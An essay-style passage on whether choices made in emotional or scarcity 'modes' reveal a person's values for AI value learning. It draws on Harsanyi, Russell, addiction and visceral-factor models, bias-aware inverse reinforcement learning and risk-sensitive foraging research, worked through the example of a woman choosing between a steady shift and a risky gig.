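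Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behavior, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotions that hinder rational choice at the time. On this account, something a person wants can be bad for him only because it conflicts with his own deeper preferences. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected that excluding decisions made rashly or in strong excitement endangers personal freedom.

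Freedom to choose may be worth something in itself. Harsanyi assigned it a positive value V, so that an option with a lower outcome W₂ is as permissible as one with a higher outcome W₁ if W₂ + V is at least W₁. He was arguing against moral codes that regulate every minute of people's lives, but the same comparison applies to an assistant. If the woman really does overrate the gig, steering her to the shift gains her 10 a week on average. But if she values choosing her own work at more than 10 a week, the assistant makes her worse off even though it is right about her mistake.

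Russell has a similar worry about nudges, which present choices in ways that lead people toward supposedly better ones, because each nudge relies on somebody's definition of a better life. He suggests aids that show people the longer-term consequences of their decisions and let them decide which direction to take. Such an assistant would tell the woman that the gig pays four times in ten, and then book whichever job she picked.

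The objection to designers' judgment is a good reason not to discard choices casually, but it doesn't show that keeping them all is neutral. If a designer keeps every choice, the fitted preference depends on how often the woman was broke, which was a matter of luck.

Other people can also trigger a person's modes. Russell argues that social media algorithms that maximize clicks learn to change users' preferences so that the users' clicks become easier to predict. If choices made in a mode reveal values just as well as any others, a company could frighten people, record what they clicked on and say it was giving them what they valued. The revealed-values view needs a rule about who may trigger a mode, and the choices themselves don't provide one.

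### Evolved adaptations as the definition of human values

One essay for AI alignment researchers bases value learning on evolutionary psychology. It starts by arguing that an AI trying to learn human values needs at least a definition of "human values". The long-standing proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The essay objects that nobody can be sure this process would converge, or converge on only one answer. Evolutionary psychology, by contrast, is an existing science that tries to explain what people want and why, and it can be used without settling moral philosophy first.

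On this definition, human values are the preferences among outcomes that people evolved as social animals. Some serve the individual and her kin, such as liking parks and mild weather, or wanting all the money in the local banks. Others are compromises that allow groups to function, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to other people. Together they rank outcomes only roughly and partially. Under these values, killing everyone would clearly be terrible, but many other questions remain open, and different societies can answer them differently.

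The essay acknowledges that much of current evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and that people and AIs would have to nearly complete the science before they could finish learning values from it. The proposal is also meant for AIs that are already nearly aligned and want to learn human values.

One attraction of the approach is its "theory of errors". Adaptations fitted the conditions in which humans evolved, so they are most likely to go wrong where conditions have changed. For example, a taste for sugar and fat now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. An AI could satisfy that taste, serve the tastes people would have if they had evolved in their present environment, or look for a compromise. It might also develop better appetite drugs, so that people's behavior suited their surroundings again.

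The essay acknowledges that evolutionary psychology provides no way to choose among these, so it looks at what societies do. Societies mostly leave people alone when the stakes are low, but warn, nudge and shame them when the stakes are high. Most people approve, because they like sugar but also don't want to die. Where a serious mismatch has no easy fix, the essay returns to something much like extrapolated volition: what people would say if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point.

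The essay locates values in the adaptations behind choices rather than taking the choices at face value, so a choice can fail to reflect them. It also counts the compromises that restrain individual wants as part of a person's values, so someone who robs a bank when her rent is due has acted on one part of her values against another. It ends by appealing to what people would say on reflection, which gives up the claim that a choice made in a mode reveals values without further approval.

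We can't use the theory of errors to judge the choice made by the woman with the two jobs until we know what the scarcity response evolved to do. If its function was to reach a threshold that the safe option couldn't reach, then taking the gig serves the same function in a new setting. If a rent notice also prompts her to take the gig in weeks when the shift would have covered the rent, the response has misfired. To distinguish these cases, the machine needs information about her rent as well as her evolutionary history.

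### Whether a past function makes a present value

A response may have evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce, without serving anything that a person now cares about. Some welfare economists would discount even well-informed preferences where people have an inborn tendency to pursue reproductive fitness at the expense of their own welfare.

A defender can reply that the view never required people to want fitness, only the things that evolution led them to want. The alignment essay makes the same distinction when it says that even values perfectly adapted to the present would not be a wish for fitness. This reply answers the charge of confusing the two kinds of goal, but it also makes evolutionary function less important to the argument. A past function helps show that a pattern of choices comes from a motive rather than random noise, but it doesn't show that the motive should guide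 an assistant.

Culture is a problem for the essay's definition in particular. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that forming societies and arguing about morals influenced the values humans ended up with. Russell's example of second-century Romans suggests the influence was large. They enjoyed gladiatorial slaughter and ran an economy on slavery, and few people today would want a machine to carry out those Romans' preferences. Human biology has changed little since then, so most of the difference must come from culture.

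The essay's view is partly compatible with this, because its ranking is incomplete and societies can fill in the rest. But people sometimes use what they have learned from their culture to reject an evolved response, as when someone raised to distrust outsiders comes to see that distrust as shameful. A definition that counts only the adaptations makes it hard to say why that person's considered rejection should matter more than the distrust.

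### Wanting others to have less

A person in a status mode may want a rival to fail, and a person in a coalition mode may want the other side to suffer. If choices made in a mode reveal values, these wants are values too, and a machine that served everybody's values would have to help satisfy them.

Harsanyi argued that even some true preferences must be left out when adding up what is good for society, in particular "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". In his theory, people's moral obligations to one another rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and no amount of goodwill toward one person could oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed. He imagined a sadist alone in the universe who enjoyed believing,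 wrongly, that others were being tormented, and thought this was better than the same person being miserable.

Russell shows what is at stake with a small model. Alice's own well-being is w_A and Bob's is w_B, and each may also care about the other:

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA w_A

C_AB is how much Alice cares about Bob, and C_BA is how much he cares about her. If Robbie maximizes the sum of the two utilities, Alice's well-being gets a weight of 1 + C_BA and Bob's gets 1 + C_AB. Suppose Bob is indifferent to Alice and she dislikes him, with C_AB = −0.5. Each unit of well-being that Robbie gives Bob then counts half as much as a unit given to Alice. If C_AB falls below −1, Robbie does best by harming Bob. Harsanyi's exclusion amounts to replacing the negative C_AB with zero, which makes Bob count as much as Alice.

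Sadism is rare, but Russell points out that envy and pride have much the same mathematical effect. Suppose Alice is better off than Bob, takes pride p in each unit of the gap and is envied by Bob at a rate e. Her utility is w_A + p(w_A − w_B), and his is w_B − e(w_A − w_B), so the total is

w_A + w_B + (p − e)(w_A − w_B)

When pride and envy are equally strong, they cancel out, so Robbie ignores relative standing even without a rule requiring him to. If pride is stronger, he widens the gap. If envy exceeds pride by more than 1, he makes Alice worse off even when Bob gains nothing. Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a flood had killed one of the farmer's children and destroyed his house and fields. The farmer said he was pretty happy because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

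Many ordinary purchases are partly like this. The economist Fred Hirsch called a good positional if part of its perceived value comes from being scarce or better than what other people have, as with an Olympic medal, an exclusive address or an expensive car. When one person moves up in relative position, someone else must move down.

Slides from a talk by Russell (2019) include the instruction to "zero out" preferences based on sadism, pride and envy, but *Human Compatible* is more tentative. One difficulty is that envy can hide affection. Suppose Alice's choices show that she would give up 0.2 units of her own well-being to provide Bob with one. She may care about him with a weight of 0.2 and feel no envy, or care about him with a weight of 0.8 and have an envy of 0.5. In the second case, envy lowers the weight on his well-being to 0.3 and raises the weight on her own to 1.5, which gives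 the same ratio of 0.2. Robbie can't tell from her choices which case is true, but removing the envy would leave her unchanged in the first and make her four times as generous in the second.

Russell also worries that pride and envy might be essential to self-esteem, especially in their milder forms of self-respect and admiration for others. He cites social identity theorists, who hold that self-esteem depends on people's standing within their groups and on how those groups compare with others. Much of what people mean by standing and loyalty is therefore relative, so a rule that removed every relative preference would remove two of the ends that made the revealed-values view attractive. Football supporters, for example, want the other team to lose, and hardly anyone would call that antisocial. Harsanyi mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's more general distinction between legitimate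 and illegitimate interests, but adds that Nelson offered no clear test for telling them apart. Russell's later paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* still lists evil preferences and positional goods among the open problems.

A defender of the revealed-values view can accept excluding malicious preferences. A person may in fact value malice, and the machine can learn this accurately and then refuse to act on it for the sake of the people it would hurt. But this refusal requires a premise about what people owe one another, which cannot be derived from any record of choices. The malicious person may not reach that premise by reflection either. *David Althaus's Shortform* argues that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might survive even a long period of reflection. Someone could think carefully about her hatred of a rival group and decide to keep it, and the case for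 refusing to help her would still rest on the interests of the people she hates.

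## The view that modes are biases to correct

The woman with the rent due might want the same things all year but pursue them badly once the notice arrives. On this view, taking the gig reflects a bias, and a machine that treated the choice as evidence of what she wants would help her repeat the mistake. It should instead learn from the choices she makes in calmer weeks, or work out how the scarcity mode distorts her choices and correct for it.

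### A hot mode and a cold mode

The best-known formal version of this idea is a model of addiction that the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published in 2004. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) explains the model to a general audience and simulates an extended version of it. In the model's cold mode, a person chooses what she most prefers, with the future in mind. In the hot mode, she uses the drug whether or not she prefers to. Cues trigger the hot mode, which is brief, and she knows she is prone to it.

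Each week, while in the cold mode, she chooses a way of life, a, from parties where the drug is around, quiet evenings at home, and a stay in rehabilitation. She also decides whether to use the drug or try to abstain. If she tries to abstain, she enters the hot mode with probability h(s, a), where s is her addictive state, a number that tends to rise when she uses and fall when she abstains. Past use makes her more sensitive to cues, so h rises with s. The probability is also higher at parties than at home, and it is zero in rehabilitation.

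The probability q that she uses the drug that week is 1 if she plans to use it, and h(s, a) if she tries to abstain. She picks the plan with the highest value of

u(s, a) + q b(s) + δ [q V₁ + (1 − q) V₀]

In this formula, u is her well-being that week without the drug, b is the pleasure the drug adds, and δ is the weight she gives to the future. V₁ is the value of the future she can expect after a week with the drug, and V₀ is its value after a week without it. Using the drug tends to lower the value of her future, because higher addictive states damage her health and income.

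In the simulation of a drug resembling heroin, h rises to as much as 0.8 a week, and staying at home halves it. Suppose someone faces those odds, and each use costs her 20 more in the future than it gives her in pleasure. A party is worth 5 more to her than an evening at home, and rehabilitation is worth 10 less. Compared with a sober week at home, her plans have these values:

- Going to parties and using the drug: 5 − 20 = −15
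- Going to parties and trying to abstain: 5 − 0.8 × 20 = −11
- Going into rehabilitation: −10
- Staying at home and trying to abstain: −0.4 × 20 = −8

So she stays at home, and still uses the drug in 40 percent of weeks. A machine that fitted scores to the record of her use would score abstaining only ln(60/40), or about 0.4, above using, which is a slight preference. Her decision to stay at home is better evidence, because she gives up 5 to reduce her chance of using by 40 percentage points, so each use must leave her at least 12.5 worse off. Recovering addicts take much stronger precautions, such as admitting themselves to locked clinics or taking a medicine that makes them sick if they drink alcohol.

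The model treats only some drug use as a mistake. In its simulation of a drug resembling cigarettes, people smoke deliberately at first and try to stop only when their health begins to suffer. Smoking can therefore be good evidence of what someone wants in one week and worthless in another, and a machine would have to know which mode the person was in to tell the difference.

The case for calling hot-mode choices mistakes comes from neuroscience. The brain's dopamine system learns to predict how rewarding an option will be. When monkeys learn that a cue precedes a reward, their dopamine response shifts from the reward to the cue, and larger rewards produce larger responses. Addictive drugs trigger dopamine directly, so the system learns to predict more pleasure than they deliver. Other experiments separate wanting from liking. For example, injecting amphetamine into part of a rat's brain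 makes the rat want a reward more but not like it more. Berridge and Aldridge likewise attribute cue-triggered craving to a change in "decision utility", the value that governs a choice, as distinct from the pleasure that follows.

The standard for welfare is therefore the cold mode's preferences. Hot-mode choices don't count as evidence of what is good for a person, although their consequences still affect her. By this standard, taxing addictive drugs can make people worse off, because a tax does little to prevent compulsive use but takes money from people who were unlucky enough to become addicted. In the heroin-like simulation, the best policy was a subsidy of 11 percent of the price. These results, which Bernheim and Rangel call preliminary, don't account for harm to other people.

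They are more confident about policies that help people control themselves. If a pharmacy filled orders for a drug only the next day, for instance, people would have to plan their use. An assistant could similarly let the woman book her work before the rent notice arrives, or wait a day before confirming a gig.

### Hunger, pain and the empathy gap

Addictive drugs interfere with the brain in an unusual way, so the model may not apply to ordinary modes. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, made a broader argument about what he called visceral factors, which include hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, craving and emotions. These feel good or bad in themselves and change how attractive other things are. For example, hunger is unpleasant and makes food more appealing.

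Loewenstein distinguished the value that a person's behavior implies she places on something from the value she thinks it is in her interest to place on it. When a visceral factor such as sleepiness is weak, the two values are close, and someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early. The difference grows as the factor becomes stronger, until at the extreme a driver falls asleep at the wheel. The bias is the difference between the two values, so eating because of hunger is not a bias in itself.

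Strong visceral factors also narrow attention to the relevant good, to the present and to oneself. Loewenstein expected a hungry person to become impatient for food, but to be about as patient as anyone else about money she can't spend on food. Sensory contact matters as well as delay. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, children found it harder to wait for a better treat when they could see either that treat or the less preferred one. A machine that modeled hunger as a general increase in impatience would miss both effects.

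People also underestimate visceral factors that they aren't feeling at the moment, which Loewenstein and his colleagues call an empathy gap. In a study by Christensen-Szalanski, most expectant mothers said they would rather give birth without anesthesia, and most changed their minds once labor began to hurt, including women who had given birth before.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested whether people make this kind of error in both directions. They offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, who chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch, when they would usually be full, and others late in the afternoon, when they would usually be hungry. Delivery also came at one of these two times, making four groups of 50. When the snacks arrived, everyone could choose again.

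| When choosing | At delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Switched from fruit at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | about 55% | 82% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 69% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 62% |

Those who expected to be hungry at delivery chose more unhealthy snacks, so people did allow for their future hunger, but their current hunger also influenced them. Among people who would be full at delivery, being hungry when they chose raised the share of unhealthy snacks from 26 to 44 percent. Among those who would be hungry at delivery, being full when they chose lowered it from 78 to about 55 percent. Hungry and full people therefore misjudged what they would want in the opposite state by similar amounts.

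The last column shows that most people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack at delivery, even if they had been full both times. Those who were full both times could have predicted their appetite from how they felt when they first chose. Read and van Leeuwen think these people were asking their future selves for self-control that they weren't willing to exercise now. A machine that attributed every switch to a hunger mode would therefore overestimate the effect of hunger. The experiment also used the time of day as a proxy for hunger, and the time of day may have affected the choices in other ways.

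### Old responses to modern cues

Evolutionary mismatch is a reason to expect errors outside addiction. If an ancestral cue now appears without the danger or opportunity it used to signal, or a company manufactures the cue, the evolved response can do a lot of harm and achieve nothing. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, point out that the brain's automatic processes evolved to solve problems of evolutionary importance. The choices these processes produce therefore need not satisfy economists' axioms.

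Read and van Leeuwen note that manufacturers engineer snacks such as chocolate bars for immediate appeal, with plenty of sugar, salt and fat. Some businesses also trigger modes on purpose. Loewenstein mentions cookie shops that vent baking smells into shopping malls, and salespeople who insist that an offer is about to expire because they know the customer's excitement won't last.

On this argument, a machine could test whether the condition that the cue used to signal is actually present. People who watched a crime program and then preferred best-selling products were in no danger, so blending into a crowd couldn't protect them. The rent notice is different because the woman really could lose her home.

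The test doesn't identify every mistake. Loewenstein notes that extreme fear can cause panic or paralysis when the danger is real, so a response may fail even in the conditions for which it evolved. A response to a false cue may also give people something they want. Dessert after a large meal meets no nutritional need, but many people wouldn't want a machine to take it away.

### Teaching a machine to allow for bias

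A machine can keep the choices people make in a suspect mode and model the bias, rather than delete them all, which would erase the poorest people's records.

Suppose the rent notice sometimes puts the woman into a hot mode in which she always takes the gig, and the rest of the time she chooses as she does when she has savings, taking it one week in ten. Her record in rent weeks, when she takes it eight times in ten, then implies a chance h of entering the hot mode that satisfies

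h + (1 − h) × 0.1 = 0.8

This gives an h of about 0.78, and the machine would conclude that her wants hadn't changed. But an h of zero and a real change in her wants would fit her choices equally well, as the impossibility theorem for inferring preferences implies. Bernheim and Rangel recognize this problem and suggest adding data on people's intentions. The share of smokers who relapse within a week of deciding to quit for good, for example, is a clue to how often cues cause mistakes. The woman could similarly tell the assistant on Sunday which job she intends to take on Monday, though the snack experiment suggests she may misjudge what she will want by then.

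Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman applied this approach to preference inference in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their method computes how a person would act under many different combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and gives more weight to the combinations that would have produced the observed behavior.

In one example, a man walks through a town that has a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. He ends up at the farther branch, which is on the way to the cafe. If he had only wanted donuts, he would have gone to the nearer one. It is more likely that he set out for the cafe and gave in when he passed the donuts.

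Hyperbolic discounting can produce this change of mind. It divides the value of a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience. In a made-up example, k is 1, t is in minutes, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 20. At the start, the nearer donut shop is three minutes away and the cafe six, so the discounted values are 10/4 = 2.5 for the donut and 20/7, or about 2.9, for the cafe. The man sets off for the cafe. Four minutes later, he reaches the door of the farther donut shop, where the donut is worth 10 and the cafe only 20/3, or about 6.7, so he goes in. A machine that considered the possibility of hyperbolic discounting would infer from his route that he prefers the cafe, and might suggest a route that passes no donut shops.

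Evans and his colleagues also showed such behavior to human subjects, who often explained it by similar biases. But their model is limited for studying modes because its discounting depends on delay, whereas Loewenstein's visceral factors also depend on what a person can see, smell or feel. Treating the woman's scarcity mode as a bias would require a planner that changes when the mode's trigger appears.

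The designer of such a system has to decide in advance which biases it will consider. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. They still had to either give the network tasks in which the person's rewards were already known or assume that she was close to rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* (2021) that the gain over the usual Boltzmann rule was very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network, which planned less reliably than an exact method would.

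Chan, Critch and Dragan asked how much a machine could learn about a person's rewards if it knew the person's bias exactly. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, so they could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds could make a person's behavior more informative about their rewards than perfectly rational behavior.

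In their driving example, a rational driver merges between two cars and stays in the lane whether or not she cares much about speed, so her driving doesn't reveal how much she cares. A short-sighted driver merges if she doesn't care much about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she does. In the simulation, the machine had to identify the driver's reward function from four possibilities. It learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but watching one who planned only three steps ahead removed about half of its uncertainty.

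Random errors can help for a similar reason. If the woman always chose the better option, she would take the shift every week, whether it was slightly or much better. If she sometimes makes errors, their frequency indicates how large the difference is.

A machine loses more by discarding choices made in a mode if those choices still vary with what the person wants. In the Bernheim and Rangel model they don't, because everyone in the hot mode uses the drug. But if the woman merely overrates the gig's chance of paying, she will still turn down a gig that pays too little. Given the size of her error, a machine could then learn about what she wants from her choices in rent weeks.

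The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the machine apply the Boltzmann rule to simulated people with systematic biases, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann rule. However, each simulated person had a single known kind of irrationality. Real people have several at once, and nobody can directly observe their true rewards to check what the machine infers.

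Two papers from 2026 extend the method to mistakes that fit no fixed formula. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study people who are still learning what they like, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers people who are slightly mistaken. Neither approach suits a strong mode that keeps coming back. If the woman overrates the gig every time her rent is due, she isn't learning from experience, and her mistake is too large to count as slight.

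### Whether the calm self is the real one

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to correcting people's choices in this way. They argue that much of behavioral welfare economics imagines a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that interferes with her choices. The economist's job is then to remove the shell's effects and recover what the inner agent wants. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists, or that people would have consistent preferences if they made no errors.

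Their argument can start with a man who takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria display and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Someone like him with unlimited attention, memory and reasoning ability might still find the cake more appealing when he sees it first. That wouldn't necessarily mean he had reasoned badly, because logic doesn't determine how much anyone should like cake.

This objection is strongest if the woman misjudges the odds. If she thinks a gig with a 0.4 chance of paying has a 0.563 chance, perfect reasoning with good information would correct her. But she may know the odds and simply care more about her home because of the notice on the table. Better reasoning wouldn't tell her how much her home should matter. A machine that relied on her choices from calmer weeks would be choosing one of her valuations over another, and being calm when she made those choices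 doesn't make that valuation the true one.

Calm people also make mistakes. The expectant mothers who calmly planned to do without anesthesia seem to have underestimated the pain. The employees in Amsterdam who were full underestimated how much they would want an unhealthy snack when hungry. If the woman decided on a quiet Sunday never to take a gig, she might have forgotten how frightening it is to face eviction. A machine that always deferred to her cold mode would include such mistakes in its account of what she wants.

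Bernheim and Rangel have a partial answer for addiction. They argue that the mistake lies in the brain's forecast of pleasure, which an experimenter can compare with the pleasure itself, and they deny that the two modes are separate selves with separate preferences. That evidence doesn't automatically apply to hunger or fear. On their account, the brain's forecasts for ordinary goods have a normal relation to the experience that follows, and acting on a gut feeling is often sensible. Even for drugs, the comparison shows a mistake only if pleasure is the right standard, which is a normative assumption.

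### Discarding choices only on independent evidence

A more general reply was available before Infante and his colleagues wrote. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel set out a way of judging welfare that doesn't require an inner agent or a true self. They describe each choice by the options on offer and by its ancillary conditions, meaning circumstances that may affect the choice but that the analyst doesn't consider relevant to how good the options are. The order of dishes in a cafeteria is one example. Their central rule is:

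x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, under any of the conditions that count

If someone chooses x under some conditions and y under others, the rule doesn't rank them. If we take the woman's usual choice in each kind of week and treat her mode as an ancillary condition, the rule doesn't rank the shift and the gig. But if she would choose the shift with a loan of 30 over the gig in both kinds of week, then the shift with the loan is better for her, and the assistant can offer it without deciding which of her states to trust.

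The analyst may discard a choice only if evidence other than the choice itself shows that something went wrong. Bernheim and Rangel's standard example is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. She was trying to cross safely but misread the situation, and she would thank anyone who pulled her back, so nobody concludes from her choice that she wanted to be hit.

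The same test applies to calm choices. If an expectant mother turned down anesthesia because she underestimated how much labor would hurt, the analyst can discard that decision and keep her later one. The framework therefore doesn't assume that calm people know best. But it leaves many options unranked when a person's choices vary with her mode, as with the employees who chose fruit for next week and took chocolate when the week came. The analyst must also decide which circumstances are ancillary. If the unpaid rent is part of what makes a job good or bad for the woman, her choices in the two kinds of week don't conflict.

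A weak standard of evidence would let anyone with power over a machine dismiss choices they disliked. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of homosexuality, which doctors long classified as a disorder because it departed from a norm, without evidence that anyone's decision-making had malfunctioned. They therefore ask for a "high scientific threshold" before anyone concludes that a person's choices and preferences diverge. Evidence that the woman was frightened when she took the gig wouldn't meet that threshold, but evidence that she overestimated how often it paid might. If the notice only made her care more about keeping her home, her choices from both kinds of week would stay in the record.

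## The view that aims stay fixed while circumstances change

The woman may want the same things every week and still have good reason to take the shift one week and the gig the next. Winning 100 does more for her when she needs it to keep her home. On this view, her preference for the gig depends on her circumstances and follows from aims that never change. Behavioral ecologists, who study how animals' behavior suits their surroundings, have built models of this kind since about 1980.

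### A small bird in winter

Suppose a small bird must eat 12 seeds by dusk to survive the night and has time to visit one more feeder. One feeder always holds three seeds, and the other is equally likely to hold six or none. A bird that has already eaten ten should visit the first, because three more seeds will save it. A bird that has eaten seven should gamble on the second, because three more seeds would not be enough. Each feeder holds three seeds on average, and both birds are trying to survive the night.

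The ecologist David Stephens formalized this reasoning in 1981 as the energy-budget rule. An animal should avoid risk when it is getting enough food to meet its needs and seek risk when it is not. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* recounts that the first evidence came from yellow-eyed juncos. Caraco and colleagues let these birds choose between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. The juncos preferred the fixed feeder when food was plentiful and the varying one when they were running short.

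Later tests have given the rule less support. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes the evidence for it across a large literature as weak. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats that could travel quickly between patches spent less time in risky patches than in steady ones, although both kinds gave the same average reward. When longer travel made food harder to get, the rats spent equal time in both, so they no longer avoided risk but didn't seek it either.

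The rule may also be too simple. Lim and colleagues argue that an animal's best attitude to risk changes along a curve, and that it should be indifferent to risk when its budget is very high or very low. For example, a bird that has eaten only two seeds will die whichever feeder it visits, so it has no reason to prefer one.

### One utility for both jobs

The same reasoning applies to the shift and the gig. Suppose the woman's utility is the money she earns, plus 100 if she can pay the rent of 80. The earlier account that put the rent into her reward function has the same form, but with a bonus of 40.8 instead of 100.

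| | Shift | Gig |
|---|---|---|
| With savings | 50 + 100 = 150 | 40 + 100 = 140 |
| Without savings | 50 | 0.4 × (100 + 100) = 80 |

She should take the shift when she has savings and the gig when she has none. Both choices follow from the same utility function, so neither is a mistake.

Suppose a machine has data on the jobs and what they pay, but not on her savings or her rent. It assumes that earning x is worth xᵃ to her, where a measures her taste for risk. If a is 1, only average pay matters, and an a above 1 means she likes to gamble. She prefers the gig if 0.4 × 100ᵃ is greater than 50ᵃ, which requires an a above about 1.32. The machine would infer that her taste for risk rises above 1.32 in some weeks and falls below it in others, and it could find no reason for the change.

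This error matters when a new job comes up, such as one that pays 75 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 45. Anyone with an a above 1.32 would choose it over the shift, so the machine would book it for her in a week when it inferred that she wanted risk. But 75 doesn't cover the rent, so the new job is worth only 45 to her, and she would turn it down for the shift, which is worth 50. A machine that had her utility function and bank balance would predict this refusal, even if it had no record of her being offered such a job.

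### The desperation threshold

*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) applies the small bird's problem to people. The agents in its model repeatedly choose between working alone, cooperating with a group and exploiting a group that cooperates. Working alone leaves an agent's resources unchanged. Cooperating produces a net gain unless someone in the group is an exploiter. An exploiter gains 5 units if it succeeds and loses 10 if it is punished, which happens a third of the time, so the average gain is zero. An agent's fitness rises steadily with its resources, but it incurs a fixed penalty if they fall below a desperation threshold, which represents basic needs.

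Agents near or below the threshold do best by exploiting others, because one success could lift them over it. Harsher punishment hardly changes this, since they will be below the threshold anyway if they fail. Agents who are slightly better off should work alone even when most other people are trustworthy, because one bad partner could push them under. Those with plenty should cooperate if they can trust others enough. An observer who couldn't see the agents' resources might take them for a thief, a loner and a good neighbor, although each would act as the others do if placed in their position. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* reports that being below a threshold also led people to steal in a laboratory game, though only a small cash bonus was at stake.

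de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, looked for the threshold outside the laboratory. They invited 232 French and 240 British adults to fill in a survey every month for a year. One part offered seven choices between a 50 percent chance of €800 and a certain amount, which ranged from €100 to €700. The money was hypothetical.

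De Courson and colleagues model utility as nearly flat below the threshold, steep around it and gently rising above it. People just above the threshold should refuse even good bets, because they could lose a lot. People well below it should accept even bad ones. Risk taking should therefore follow a V shape, falling as people get poorer and then rising again among the very poorest. They stress that under this model "the taste for risky outcomes is unchanged".

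They measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared a household's income with its unavoidable costs, such as rent and energy. The subjective measure asked people how likely they were to become destitute or to lose a suitable home or job. The table shows how many answers were extreme. Risk takers accepted more than four of the seven bets, so they accepted at least one that paid less on average than the certain amount. Risk avoiders accepted no bets.

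| | Risk takers | Risk avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 6% | 17.4% |
| Poorest 5%, objective measure | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Poorest 5%, subjective measure | 12% | 23.7% |

Extreme caution and extreme risk taking were both more common among the poorest, although the increase in risk takers on the objective measure could easily be due to chance. If a machine averaged poor people's choices, the result would suggest that poverty makes people cautious and would hide the minority who take risks.

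The evidence for the V is mixed. It appeared when de Courson and colleagues used the subjective measure and fitted two straight lines that met at a turning point. Risk taking rose steeply as resources fell below that point, but only 3.9 percent of the answers lay there. A smooth curve did not fit the same data significantly better than a single straight line. On the objective measure, the rise among the very poorest was not statistically significant.

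The objective measure left out savings, which are decisive in the woman's case, so people's own judgment may have reflected their circumstances more accurately. But someone who is panicking for an unrelated reason might both overstate the danger of losing her home on the subjective measure and accept wild bets, so a threat mode could have produced the answers without any threshold. Confusion is a less likely explanation, because people with fewer resources were no more likely to contradict themselves on the seven bets.

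### When help makes an animal bolder

In an experiment, gray jays, which store food for the winter, took a riskier option more often, on average, after researchers gave each bird 250 raisins to hoard. The birds could choose one raisin 5 cm inside a tunnel or three raisins 45 cm inside another. The deeper raisins took longer to reach and so exposed the bird to more danger. If a shortage pushes people and animals into gambling, the extra food might have been expected to make the jays more careful.

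Nevai, Waite and Passino (2007), in *State-dependent choice and ecological rationality*, explain this with an S-shaped fitness curve. If x is the size of the hoard as the bird perceives it, its fitness is

V(x) = xᵐ / (xᵐ + cᵐ)

Here c is the hoard at which fitness reaches half its maximum, and m sets how steep the curve is. The value of a tunnel is then

g V′(x) − d V(x)

where g is the number of raisins, V′(x) is the fitness that each one adds and d is the chance that a predator kills the bird. A jay with a tiny hoard gains little from extra raisins, because it will probably starve anyway. As the hoard grows toward the steep part of the curve, each raisin adds more, and the deep tunnel becomes more attractive. Beyond that, extra raisins matter less and the bird has more to lose.

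With m = 4.5, c = 1,000 and the paper's other settings, a jay that perceives a hoard of 500 items picks the deep tunnel about 23 percent of the time. Adding 250 items raises the rate to 39 percent. For a jay that starts with 1,250 items, adding 250 lowers the rate from 18 percent to 10 percent.

The woman could respond in the same way. Suppose her rent is 130 and she has no savings. Neither job can cover it, so she takes the shift, which pays more on average. A gift of 30 would make her switch to the gig, because winning 100 would now save her home. When the rent was 80, a loan of 30 had the opposite effect. A machine that had learned only that money makes her cautious would predict her choice wrongly, even though her aims hadn't changed.

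The jay experiment is weak evidence. No single bird changed its choices significantly, and Nevai and colleagues built their model to explain a result they already had. The model works only if a jay acts as though it has about 1,000 items, although it hoards tens of thousands a year. They argue that this would be sensible, since other animals steal from the hoard and much of it rots in warm autumns. But an S-shaped curve can account for either more or less caution, so it gives a testable prediction only when someone knows where the animal is on the curve.

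### Starlings that seemed irrational

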